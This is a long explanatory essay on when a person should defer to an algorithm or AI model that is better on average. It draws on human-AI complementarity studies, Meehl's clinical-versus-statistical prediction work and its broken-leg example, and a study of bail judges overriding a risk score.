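# When a particular person should defer to a system that is better on average

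## What "better on average" leaves open

Formulas, algorithms and AI models now make judgments that people used to make alone, such as whether a scan shows disease, whether a defendant will return for trial, or when a car should brake. Researchers often compare such a system with people doing the same task and report that the system is better on average, meaning that it makes fewer or less serious errors across all the people and cases in the study. A doctor, driver or patient who hears this can still either defer, which means adopting the system's answer or letting it act, or rely on their own judgment in the case at hand.

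A system's average advantage is a reason to defer to it, but the strength of that reason depends on how well the average describes this person and this case. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) put nearly 4,000 questions to an AI model and to small committees of people. The model answered 65.3% correctly and the committees 62.5%. Someone who always picked the correct answer when either the model or the committee had it would have scored 78.0%.

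That gap of almost 13 points is the most that choosing between the two answers could add, and the achievable gain is probably smaller. If two people guess coin tosses at random, each is right half the time, and someone who always picked the correct guess when there was one would be right three times in four, even though neither guesser knows anything the other doesn't. The gap is useful only where somebody can tell in advance which cases the humans will get right. Shi and colleagues tried several rules for choosing between the two answers, many of them based on how confident each side was, and on average the rules did not improve on the better of the two.

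### Three averages in one claim

The claim that a system beats people rests on averages over the people who decide, the cases they decide, and the people affected by the result. Each average can mislead in a different way.

A human error rate of 14% may mean that everyone errs 14% of the time, or that half the deciders err 5% of the time and the other half 23%. It also matters who the humans were and how the researchers scored them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with members of the public recruited online. The model scored 68.9%. The main comparison uses the humans' majority-vote score of 49.9%, but the same people scored 43.5% individually. A chemist could not learn much from either human score about how well she would do on the chemistry questions.

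The model's 19-point lead is also an average over very different tasks. On Big-Bench, a broad collection of test questions, the lead was 32 points. On Hidden Agenda, a test of spotting deception, the human majority scored 83.3% and the model 81.7%, a difference of one answer on 60 items. That is far too small a difference to call the humans better, but they were nowhere near 19 points behind. A system's or person's conditional performance is how well they do within a specified group of cases. For someone judging a possible deception, conditional performance on such cases is the relevant figure when deciding whether to defer.

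A system's treatment effect, a term from medical trials, is the difference in outcome between using it and not using it. Suppose a hospital monitoring system halves every patient's risk of a complication, but its false alarms and needless tests do as much harm as three complications per hundred patients. Nine patients in ten start with a risk of 5%, and the tenth with a risk of 30%. The average risk falls by 3.75 points, from 7.5% to 3.75%, which outweighs the harm of 3 points, so the system is worth having on average. But nine patients in ten gain only 2.5 points, less than the harm, so the system leaves them worse off. The average benefit is positive only because the tenth patient gains 15 points.

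The numbers are invented, but the pattern is common. *Graphing and reporting heterogeneous treatment effects through reference classes* points out that the risk before treatment is highly skewed for many diseases, so an average effect can support good decisions for a population while misrepresenting the effect on a large share of its members. The review *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* notes that even in strongly positive trials, some patients get no benefit and may still suffer adverse effects.

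Statisticians call this variation heterogeneity. Another review, *Predictive approaches to heterogeneous treatment effects*, defines it as "non-random variation in the direction or magnitude of a treatment effect" between subgroups. "Non-random" excludes differences due to luck, which can make two patients fare differently even when the treatment has the same effect on both. The review also notes that when a trial enrols a wider range of people, its result holds for a broader population, but it becomes less clear which of those people the result fits.

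A system's accuracy is also different from its treatment effect. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* distinguishes risk prediction, which estimates what is likely to happen to a patient, from treatment-effect prediction, which estimates what would change if the treatment changed. A model may forecast heart attacks very well without helping any patient live longer, because the doctor who sees the forecast may ignore it, misread it, or have already known the risk.

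### The decision rule

Let loss stand for how bad an outcome is. If all errors are equally bad, a correct answer has a loss of 0 and an error a loss of 1; otherwise worse errors get larger numbers. The rule for one person facing one case is then:

*Defer when E(system's loss | K) < E(person's loss | K).*

Here E is the expected value and K is everything known about this person and this case.

Counting errors without considering how bad each one is can give the wrong answer. Suppose that in every 100 patients, a system misses 8 diseases and raises no false alarms, while a doctor misses no diseases and raises 12 false alarms. The system makes fewer errors, but if a missed disease is five times as bad as a false alarm, its errors are as bad as 40 false alarms, compared with the doctor's 12.

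When K is nearly empty, the average is enough to decide whether to defer. If a person knows only that they and their case come from the populations the researchers sampled, the best estimate of each side's loss is the pooled average, and the person should defer. A sense of being better than most does not change this unless it carries real information about error rates, which is harder to get than it may seem.

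Once K includes more information, the expected losses conditional on K replace the pooled averages. Much of what a person learns will still not affect the choice. For example, learning that a case is easy may reduce the expected loss for both the person and the system but leave the system's lower. The decision should change only when new information changes which expected loss is lower. A fact the person has but the system lacks can do this, as can a record of the system failing on similar cases.

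*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) sets a more demanding standard, on which deferring to an expert means preferring to let the expert's opinions rather than one's own settle any decision whatever. Dorst and colleagues liken this to granting power of attorney. They prove that this preference is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. The rule above is much less demanding, since it concerns one decision with one set of stakes. A patient could sensibly defer to a system about whether to have a cheap blood test but not, on the same evidence, about whether to have an operation. Dorst and colleagues also allow for deference limited to certain questions. For example, people trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

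### A worked example

Suppose the cases that a system and a group of human deciders face fall into two groups, with these error rates.

| Cases | Share of all cases | System errs | Humans err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common group | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Uncommon group | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| All cases | 100% | 8% | 14% |

In 1,000 cases, the system makes 40 errors among the 800 common ones and 40 among the 200 uncommon ones, an error rate of 8%. The humans make 120 and 20, a rate of 14%. The system is six points better on average, but a typical human who defers to it on an uncommon case doubles the chance of an error, from 10% to 20%. Routing means sending each case to the human or to the system by a rule fixed in advance. If the system takes the common cases and the humans take the uncommon ones, the total falls to 60 errors, or 6%.

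Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, give the general form. They divide cases into "regimes", each with its own loss rate for the algorithm and for the unaided human. If regime i makes up a share pᵢ of the cases, and the algorithm's loss there is aᵢ and the human's is hᵢ, the overall loss is A = Σ pᵢaᵢ for the algorithm and H = Σ pᵢhᵢ for the human. Under their assumptions, no combination of the two can have a lower overall loss than using whichever has the smaller loss in each regime.

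The overall figures are weighted sums, so they depend on the mix of cases as well as on ability. If the uncommon group grew to half of all cases, the system and the humans would both err 12.5% of the time. If it grew further, the humans would be better on average, even though nobody's performance on either kind of case had changed. A specialist clinic that receives uncommon cases from other doctors could easily be past that point, while the published comparison, from a general hospital, favours the system.

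The gain from routing depends on telling the groups apart, and sorting errors can easily erase it. Suppose a sorting rule places 80% of the cases in each group correctly, and the cases it misplaces are typical of their group. The rule sends 160 uncommon cases to the humans, which prevents 16 errors, but it also sends them 160 common cases by mistake, which adds 16. The total is again 80 errors, the same as if the system had handled every case. The gain disappears because the common group is four times as large, so misplacing 20% of it sends the humans as many cases as correctly placing 80% of the uncommon group.

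Something similar seems to have happened in Xu and colleagues' study. The model was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of items, so there was little to gain. When the researchers routed items by confidence, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model's confidence was distributed similarly across its right and wrong answers, so it was little use for telling them apart.

So far the example has treated the humans as interchangeable. Anna, however, errs 7% of the time overall, which is better than the system's 8% even without any routing. A study that reports only the human average of 14% would not show that anyone does this well. If one decider in ten were like her, the average would still be 14% as long as the other nine averaged 14.8%.

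Anna's overall error rate also doesn't settle whether she should ignore the system. Suppose she errs on 7.5% of the common cases and 5% of the uncommon ones. She should still defer on the common cases, where the system errs only 5% of the time, and doing so lowers her overall error rate from 7% to 5%. Her colleague Ben also errs 7% of the time overall, but on 4% of the common cases and 19% of the uncommon ones. He is slightly better than the system on both, so he should never defer to it. A person who beats the system overall would be making a mistake by deferring everywhere. To know whether to defer anywhere, they need to know their own error rate on each kind of case as well as the system's.

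### Which group a case belongs to

Real cases, unlike the example, do not come with the groups already drawn. A commuter might want to know the chance that tomorrow's 8:10 train will be late, when tomorrow is a Monday in August. Over the past year, say, 10% of all trains on the line ran late, as did 20% of the 8:10s, 30% of Monday trains and 5% of August trains. Tomorrow's train belongs to all four classes, but their frequencies differ, and none of them is the frequency for the 8:10 on an August Monday. The commuter could look that up too, but a year contains only four or five such trains, so a single late one would change the figure by 20 percentage points or more.

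A reference class is the group whose record is used to estimate the chance of an outcome in an individual case, and the difficulty of choosing that group is called the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem arises for all the main interpretations of probability, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief rather than frequencies. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, argues that a proposal for doctors to interpret a patient's probabilities as degrees of belief misses the real problem, which is deciding which considerations should count.

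Medicine has mostly chosen the broadest class of patients. *Using Group Data for Individual Patients* (Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues, 2020) describes how doctors forecast for one patient from the outcomes of similar patients, and how evidence-based medicine has traditionally treated the whole trial population as similar. This was reasonable because comparing subgroups one attribute at a time, such as men with women and then diabetics with non-diabetics, carries a high risk of finding differences that don't exist and missing ones that do. Every patient also belongs to several subgroups at once. Kent and colleagues favour models that consider many of a patient's attributes together.

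A claim that a system is better on average also uses the broadest class, all the deciders and all the cases in the study. Narrowing the class makes the comparison more relevant but less certain. Suppose someone has records of 25 uncommon cases from the worked example, where the true error rates are 20% for the system and 10% for the humans. If the two sides err independently, the standard error of the measured gap, or how much it typically varies by chance, is about ten points. That is as large as the true gap, so the humans' measured lead could double or disappear by chance. It seems sensible to narrow the class only by features that plausibly affect the difference between the system and the person, and to stop while there are still enough cases for a comparison. The system's reference class matters too, because its developer may have replaced the model since the study. How far the old model's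 record applies to the new one is then a matter of judgment.

### Following, weighing and handing over

Even when the figures favour the system, a person can rely on it in several ways. They can look at its answer in each case and adopt it while keeping the power to override it, weigh the answer as one piece of evidence among others, or hand the decision over, so that the system acts and nobody reviews the case. Much research on human-AI teams concerns only the first two. Its central notion is complementarity, in which human and system together do better than either alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that this setting excludes full automation, because it assumes a human who takes advice and remains accountable for the decision.

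The philosophical case for following a system's verdict, rather than weighing it against your own reasons, is the track-record argument. According to this argument, if a source reliably outperforms you, mixing your own reasons with its verdict can only make the result less accurate, so you should replace your reasons with the verdict. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the argument but rejects its conclusion. Lange objects that no source has considered everything, that users of an opaque system may wrongly assume it has already taken their own reasons into account, and that people who stop reasoning for themselves lose the ability to notice when the system fails.

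The track-record argument is sound for a group of cases when nothing more is known to tell them apart. On the common cases above, a typical human who mixes in their own view will do worse than one who simply follows the system. The argument fails when the system reliably outperforms the person across the whole group but not in the case at hand. On a yes-or-no question, weighing both views amounts to following the system if the system always gets more weight, because its answer then wins every disagreement. Weighing makes a difference only if the weights change from case to case, and whether this helps depends on whether they change in the right direction.

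Donahue and colleagues show how much depends on knowing when the algorithm is better. In one of their examples, two regimes are equally common. The human's loss is 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second, and the algorithm's is 0.35 and 0.65, so their average losses are 0.75 and 0.5. A person who gives their own view a weight of 0.9 in the first regime and 0.1 in the second ends up with an average loss of 0.79, worse than either party alone. Weights of 0.25 and 0.75, which favor the better party in each regime, give a loss of 0.53, still worse than leaving everything to the algorithm. Choosing the better party outright in each regime would give 0.425. In another example, the averages are the same but the strengths differ more sharply: the human's losses are 1.15 and 0.35, and the algorithm's are 0.2 and 0.8. Here the weights of 0.25 and 0.75 give a loss of 0.45, which beats both parties. Partial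 trust helps when the two parties are good at very different things. Otherwise, a person who cannot tell the regimes apart with some confidence does better to follow the algorithm.

Lange calls his alternative a total evidence view, on which the system's output adds to a person's reasons instead of replacing them. In practice, the user defers by default but withholds or revisits deference in four situations: the question lies outside the domain where the system has proved reliable, there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. These are good reasons to look again, but they cannot replace the comparison of losses. Even if the system in the worked example repeats the same mistake on 5% of the common cases, a human who errs on 15% of them should still follow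 it unless they can recognise the mistake when it occurs.

Following an adviser also doesn't require accepting every answer she gives. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, writes that someone who adopts the local forecaster's probability of rain would not adopt her belief that it will rain eggplants; they would conclude that she had lost her mind. He also separates an adviser's judgment from her information. A man who has secretly seeded the clouds should not copy her 5% chance of rain, but he can still trust her judgment by believing what she would believe if she knew about the seeding.

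Someone who hands decisions over to a system gives up these corrections. They accept its performance on all future cases, including the ones they would have caught, instead of deciding afresh each time whether to follow it. They therefore need to compare the system's average performance on their own mix of cases with their own record. If Anna can only hand over everything or nothing, she should keep the decisions, because her error rate is 7% and the system's is 8%. If she can hand over only the common cases, she should do so, because that lowers the error rate to 5%.

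## Clinicians, prediction formulas and the broken leg

Psychologists were comparing people's predictions with those of formulas long before AI models existed. The classic work is *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), by the American psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl wanted to know how best to predict what a particular person would do, such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a depressed patient would attempt suicide outside hospital.

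*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retraces the dispute behind this question. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from such a home does not have an 80% chance of reoffending, because his own life determines what he will do. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill rejected this kind of argument in 1952, saying that if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients is as useless as statistics about them.

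Meehl narrowed the dispute to a question that data could settle. A clinician, his word for any human specialist, and a formula are given the same facts about a person and predict which of a few possible outcomes will occur. The formula combines the facts by a fixed procedure based on past rates, while the clinician combines them in their head. The facts can include interview notes or a nurse's impressions, because Meehl was comparing ways of combining facts, not kinds of facts.

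Meehl found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly they were chosen. In all but one, the formula roughly matched or beat the clinicians' accuracy, according to the passages reproduced in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Some formulas were very crude. The sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted parole outcomes by counting how many of 21 factors were in a prisoner's favour. When two prison psychiatrists predicted success, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the count. They also left an unknown number of doubtful cases undecided, while the count covered everyone.

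Clinicians often seem to have been good at noticing details in a case but bad at combining them into a forecast. In one of Meehl's studies, skilled judges read interviews and rated specific factors in each case. A simple index built from their ratings correlated 0.52 with the clients' later progress in 47 new cases, but the judges' own forecasts from the same interviews had no validity.

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) describe a similar case from 1941, a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of the items were psychiatrists' impressions, some highly speculative. The scale predicted the right outcome category for about 81% of all 343 patients, and the psychiatrists did so for about 45%.

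### The later meta-analyses

Meehl was cautious about his result because most of the studies predicted one of only three things (success in training, reoffending, or recovery from psychosis), and little was known about how skilled the clinicians were. Grove and several colleagues later pooled the results of 136 studies on health or human behaviour in a meta-analysis. In their summary of the results, Grove and Meehl counted a study as a win only if the difference was fairly large, equivalent to being right 60% of the time instead of 50%. The formula won 64 studies, the clinicians won 8 (about 6%), and the other 64 were roughly equal. A second meta-analysis, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, covered 48 predictions. Recht reports that the statistical method won 52% of these and the clinicians won 10%, with 38% about equal.

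The eight studies in which clinicians predicted better than the formula had no obvious feature in common, such as a field or profession. Grove and Meehl attribute these results to chance and to the clinicians having more information than the formula. Eight studies are too few to rule out a hidden pattern, but unless the pattern is known, nobody can use it to decide which cases to send to a clinician.

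In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula had and more, and the formula never had more information than they did. One example is Theodore Sarbin's study of 162 new students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk used a formula to predict their grades from their high school rank and a test score. The counsellors had both numbers, several other tests, an eight-page form each student had filled in, and an interview. Their forecasts correlated 0.69 with the women's actual grades and 0.35 with the men's, compared with 0.70 and 0.45 for the clerk's. The counsellors did no better than the clerk even though they had a good deal of private information, meaning facts that the formula was not given.

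*Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) raises the possibility that such experiments do not reflect the natural conditions of clinical judgment, and that people may do much better under those conditions. This could be true of some of the experiments, but Sarbin's counsellors were experienced staff making forecasts for real students they had interviewed.

### The broken leg

Meehl thought that people should sometimes overrule a formula. In his best-known example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. An observer who knows that Glotz has just broken his leg will put the chance for this Friday close to zero, and should override the table. Meehl returned to the problem in a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* He answered that someone who has a formula should overrule it when the case is as clear as a broken leg, and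 otherwise very seldom.

The broken leg is such a clear case for three reasons. First, the table takes no account of it, so the observer is not counting the same fact twice, as a parole officer does when he marks a prisoner down for a long record that the formula already includes. Second, the injury is rare, which explains why it is missing from the table. Ordinary disturbances such as rain, tiredness or a dull film are among the reasons Glotz stays at home one Friday in ten, and the 90% already reflects how often they occur. Third, a broken leg is easy to check. Two observers will agree about it, and an X-ray will settle any dispute.

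Most importantly, a broken leg is strong enough evidence to reverse the prediction. The odds that Glotz will go are 9 to 1, so a new fact makes staying at home more likely than going only if it is more than nine times as common on Fridays when he stays at home as on Fridays when he goes. Suppose he looks tired on 60% of the Fridays when he stays at home and 30% of those when he goes. Tiredness is then real evidence that he will stay at home, but it only lowers the odds of his going to 9 to 2, or an 82% chance. Someone who overrides the prediction whenever he looks tired will usually be wrong. A broken leg easily passes the test, which is clear even without a study of injured cinema-goers.

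Most reasons for overriding a formula are more like the tiredness. For example, a therapist may feel that a patient is more motivated than the file suggests. But motivation is not rare, colleagues may disagree about how much the patient has, the file probably reflects some of it already, and it is likely to have a moderate effect on recovery. Changing the prediction could therefore be a mistake even if the therapist is right about the patient's motivation.

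Experts who see a formula's output before deciding seem to change it too often. In a study by Melton, covered in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction tended to be less accurate than the formula alone, though this result was only borderline significant. Access to the formula did help the weaker counsellors predict as well as the better ones. Collins (2018), in *People should use their judgment … except they're often lousy at it*, quotes a similar finding by the sociologist Chris Snijders, who built a model from 5,200 purchases of computer equipment by Dutch companies. Purchasing managers did better with the model than without it, but the model did better still on its own.

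This evidence doesn't count against overriding a formula for a real broken leg. If such a fact turns up in one case in 200, a clinician who catches every one will raise overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point, far too little to show up in a meta-analysis. The studies measure the combined effect of all the changes experts make, so the harm from many bad changes may hide the benefit of the rare good ones.

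### Why scoring by average favours the formula

Recht argues that, once Meehl had set up the contest as he did, the statistical method was bound to win almost by definition. The argument uses a standard piece of decision theory. Suppose there are N people. Person i has recorded data xᵢ and an outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster makes a prediction pᵢ for each person, and a rule chosen in advance gives its loss, S(pᵢ, yᵢ). The forecaster's overall score is the average loss:

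*Average loss = (1/N) Σ S(pᵢ, yᵢ)*

Predictions may depend only on the recorded data, so two people with the same data must get the same prediction. That makes it possible to sort people into groups with identical data. Let nₓ be the number of people with data x, and let qₓ be the fraction of them for whom the event happens. The same average can then be written as a sum over groups:

*Average loss = Σ (nₓ/N) [qₓ S(p(x), 1) + (1 − qₓ) S(p(x), 0)]*

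Each bracket contains the prediction for only one group, so the best forecaster minimizes each bracket separately. This requires knowing only the group's rate, qₓ. If all errors are equally bad, the best prediction is whichever outcome is more common in the group. If the loss is (p − y)², known as the Brier score, the best prediction is qₓ itself. Either way, a table of rates is enough to make the best predictions, and a clinician working from the same data can do no better. Nobody knows the rates for future patients, but past rates are a good estimate if future patients resemble past ones.

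A clinician who knows the recovery rate can still predict less accurately than a simple rule. Suppose 70 of every 100 patients with the same recorded data will recover. A rule that predicts recovery for all of them will be right 70 times. A clinician who tries to pick out the 70 will be right only about 58 times if those choices are unrelated to who actually recovers. The clinician will correctly identify about 49 of the 70 who recover (70% of 70) and 9 of the 30 who don't (30% of 30).

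However, the argument shows only that the best possible rule is statistical, not that any particular formula is close to the best. A formula based on too few cases, or on the wrong facts, can give rates far from the true ones, and a clinician may come closer. Recht also points out that formulas go out of date as populations change, and that some medical risk scores stay the same for decades although they stop working well within years. The meta-analyses are therefore still needed, because they show that real formulas, often crude ones, usually matched or beat clinicians.

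Grove and Meehl respond to clinicians who doubt that a formula from elsewhere will work in their clinic. They argue that a formula that was 20% more accurate than clinicians in several other places could lose 10% in the move and still be ahead. That is reasonable for a recent formula and a similar group of patients, but the loss could be larger. They also make a better, practical suggestion, which is to have someone count the formula's hits and misses over a few hundred local cases.

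### A patient whose clinician knows more

Recht's argument assumes that the clinician and the formula have the same data. It doesn't cover a clinician who has learned something extra from an interview, because the relevant rate is then the one for patients who share both the recorded data and the extra fact. A forecaster who knew that rate would do at least as well on average as one who didn't, but a clinician can have the fact without knowing the rate. Everybody knows roughly what the rate is for people with a broken leg, but the clinician may have no good idea what it is for patients who seem to be hiding something.

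In the earlier example, 70 of 100 patients will recover. The formula predicts recovery for all 100, and a clinician overrides it for ten. Each correct override removes an error and each mistaken one adds one, so the clinician helps only if more than five of the ten fail to recover. Ten patients picked at random would include an average of three who fail to recover. The clinician's extra facts therefore have to be quite informative before acting on them reduces errors.

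In the last paragraph of his 1954 book, Meehl proposed studying how often clinicians are right when they say that a case is different. If they are still less accurate than the actuarial table, he wrote, we should ignore them. The comparison has to use the same cases for both. Suppose a formula is right about 70 of 100 patients, and a clinician overrides its prediction of recovery for ten of the 100. If six of those ten fail to recover, the clinician is right on 60% of the overrides, which looks worse than the formula's overall 70%. But the formula is right about only four of those ten, so the overrides raise the total from 70 correct predictions to 72.

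How strong an extra fact must be to justify overriding the formula depends on how far the formula's estimate is from the point at which the decision changes, and unequal stakes move that point. If failing to admit a suicidal patient is nine times as bad as admitting someone needlessly, it makes sense to admit anyone whose risk is above 10%. When the formula gives a patient a 4% risk, a fact that triples the odds raises it to about 11%, enough to justify admission. Such a fact is much weaker than a broken leg, and most patients admitted on that basis would not have attempted suicide. If the two errors were equally bad, the same fact would not justify overriding the formula.

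### Whether the scoring rule decides the contest

Recht calls Meehl's contest "a rigged game" because its organisers choose problems with a few fixed outcomes and machine-readable data, then score the results by averages, so statistics wins. He objects that doctors and judges often consider benefits that the score leaves out, and that the people affected by a decision care more about what happens to them than about the average.

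The second complaint is weaker than it looks. Grove and Meehl imagine a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose between a revolver with one live round and a revolver with five. With only one game, he has no average to care about, but he would be foolish not to take the revolver with one round. A patient considering an operation is in the same position when she asks how many people survive it.

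The formula for the average loss supports this reply. Each group has its own bracket in the formula, so the table that is best on average is also best for every group it distinguishes. Real formulas may do worse for unusual patients in order to do better for common ones, because they use only a few facts or combine them too simply, and so treat different patients alike. That is a good reason to look for missing facts, but not a reason to stop judging methods by how often they succeed.

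The complaint about what the score leaves out is stronger. A study may count only whether shock therapy relieves depression, while a psychiatrist and patient also care about memory loss. A psychiatrist who advises against the treatment may then score worse in the study and still be giving better advice. But this defence doesn't help a psychiatrist who claims to be better than the formula at predicting whether the depression will lift. Both are then predicting the same thing, and someone who rejects the average needs other evidence of doing better. Experience isn't that evidence, because a memory of past successes is also a kind of average, and a less reliable one than a written record.

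The obvious solution is to keep that record, and Collins quotes Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson's advice that companies should "keep score" of human decisions against the algorithm's. This works well for people who override often. A clinician who overrides a formula once a month and is right seven times out of twelve learns very little from a year's record, because someone tossing a coin would do at least as well more than a third of the time. A rare override has to be justified mainly by the fact that prompted it. That depends on whether others can confirm the fact, whether the formula has already counted it, and whether its effect is as well understood as that of a broken leg.

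## Bail judges who override a risk score

In American courts, a bail judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant may go home or must wait for trial in jail. Many courts give the judge a risk score, a formula's estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again, and a recommendation the judge can override. Meehl wanted to count how often experts are right when they overrule a formula. This is difficult with bail because nobody can see what a detained defendant would have done if released.

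Angelova, Dobbie and Yang worked around this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), which studies 37,855 cases that 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city decided between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, these judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or being arrested again before the case ends. The city's score, built from the records of its own defendants, adds up points for facts such as age, earlier arrests and convictions, and pending charges. About 16% of defendants score high enough to be recommended for detention.

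The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They released 54% of the defendants recommended for detention and detained 12% of the others. They usually decided before the hearing, from a written report. Besides the score, the report includes details of the charge, whether the defendant has a home and a telephone, and any warning from a court officer, for example that the defendant may threaten a witness. The score doesn't take these details into account, so they are private information that could justify an override.

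### The missing outcomes

When a judge detains someone despite a low risk score, there is no outcome to compare with the prediction. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same problem while consulting for a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed whether a loan officer was right to approve a loan that the company's model would have refused, but there were no such records when the officer refused a loan that the model would have approved.

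A risk score's accuracy among released defendants may differ from its accuracy among all defendants. Judges may have detained some low-scoring people because of real dangers that the score missed. The low-scoring people who went free would then be safer than low-scoring people in general, and the score would look better than it is. Judges could also have detained harmless people, which would make the score look worse.

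The share of the 62 judges who did worse than the score depends on what the detained defendants would have done if released, which is unknown. It is zero if all of them would have committed misconduct and 98% if none would have.

### Comparing each judge with the score

Judges in this city also differ in how many defendants they release, from just above 70% to over 95%. A strict judge may see little misconduct because only the safest defendants go free. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with a rule that releases the same percentage of defendants, starting with those who have the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants in the same order as the score will do exactly as well as this rule, even if the judge is more lenient than the recommendations.

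The study fills in the missing outcomes by using the way the court assigns cases. The court sits day and night with judges on rotating shifts, so people arrested at about the same time and place get a judge almost at random. Economists call this quasi-random assignment. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants, and the study can use a lenient judge's cases to estimate what would have happened to people whom a stricter judge detained.

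Suppose we want to estimate how much misconduct would result from releasing the 800 defendants with the lowest risk scores in every 1,000. Among defendants with scores that low, Judge A releases 80%, and 11% of those released commit misconduct. Judge B releases 90%, and 12% of those released commit misconduct. A straight line through these two points reaches 13% at a release rate of 100%, so if all 800 were released, about 104 would commit misconduct.

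The second step repeats this for other cutoffs. Angelova and colleagues used nine, which would release between 69% and 100% of all defendants, and drew a line for each through the results of all 62 judges. The estimated misconduct rate under the score rises from 11.5% at the strictest cutoff to 14.7% if everyone is released. Connecting the nine estimates gives the score's estimated misconduct rate at any judge's release rate.

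Judge C also releases 800 of every 1,000 defendants, but not the same 800 as the score would. Of the people Judge C releases, 15%, or 120, commit misconduct, compared with 104 of those the score would release. Judge C's overrides have therefore led to 16 more cases of misconduct without increasing the number of people released.

### How the judges did

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, according to a 2023 working paper by Angelova and colleagues. They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the score and 10% did better, and they reported the same split in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

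The result depends on extending the lines to a release rate of 100%, but many judges release nearly everyone with a low score, so the lines need not go far beyond the data. Angelova and colleagues also extended the lines only to the most lenient judge's release rate and made the assumption about everyone else that was least favourable to the score. Even then, 87% of the judges did worse than the score.

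In the raw figures, 24% of the judges beat the score, but some of them were probably lucky. Correcting for luck reduces the share to an estimated 10%, and most judges' individual results are too imprecise to show who is in that group. The differences between judges do seem to last, however. When a judge's earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate one point above the score's, the rate in later cases averaged about 0.7 points above the score's.

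The working paper also estimates that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random. That estimate is much less certain. Random release would give the same misconduct rate as releasing everyone, which is estimated at 14.7%. The actual rate among released defendants was 15.9%. Both figures can be right only if the 17% of defendants who stayed in jail were safer than those who went free, and by my arithmetic they would have had a misconduct rate of about 9%.

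It would be surprising if judges who could see the score had jailed the safer people. The estimate of 14.7% has a standard error of one point, which becomes about six points in the misconduct rate of the detained because they are only about a sixth of all defendants. The detained could easily have been riskier than the people who went free. The share of judges doing worse than chance also varies widely with the method and the cases. It is 92% with a more flexible line, 41% without an adjustment for the time of the shift, and 14% among defendants charged with felonies. In the same three checks, the share doing worse than the score stays between 78% and 98%. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that most of these judges did worse than the score, but weak that most did worse than chance.

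A judge in this court who knows nothing more about her own record should therefore follow the score's ranking of defendants, whatever share of them she chooses to release. It is harder to say whether she could find out that she belongs to the better tenth. The results also don't show that every override was a mistake. A credible threat against a witness, for example, could still be a broken-leg case that justifies overriding the score.

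### What the better judges do differently

To find out what makes some judges better, Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 judges into 43 who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the score and the remaining 19. The group of 19 therefore includes more than the better tenth, but its average misconduct rate was still 1.5 points below the score's. The rate for the other 43 was 3.5 points above the score's.

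The two groups overrode the score about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts the score uses. Angelova and colleagues modeled each group's decisions from those facts alone, and the two models led to nearly identical misconduct rates. The 19 judges did better than the model of their decisions, while the 43 did worse than theirs. This suggests the groups differ in how they use private information. Some of the difference could be luck, though, because the researchers sorted the judges by their results.

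The judges' treatment of particular details provides more direct evidence. The 43 weaker judges were 9 percentage points less likely to release a defendant with an address in another state than an otherwise similar defendant without one. For the better judges, the difference was 3 points. The weaker judges also gave less weight to a charge of violence against an adult, which predicts misconduct better than an out-of-state address does. In a survey that 28 of the judges completed, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources when deciding on money bail, and less on race and gender.

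The weaker judges also seemed to react more to vivid events that, unlike Professor Glotz's broken leg, had nothing to do with the person whose behavior they were predicting. After they heard the case of someone arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while out on bail, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed after such a case, though the difference between the groups was only borderline significant.

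The two groups did not clearly differ in experience, gender, race, political party, or whether the judges had a law degree or had been prosecutors. But former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. With only 62 judges, the study could miss fairly large differences. For instance, registered Republicans were 21 points more likely to be in the better group, but the standard error was 15 points.

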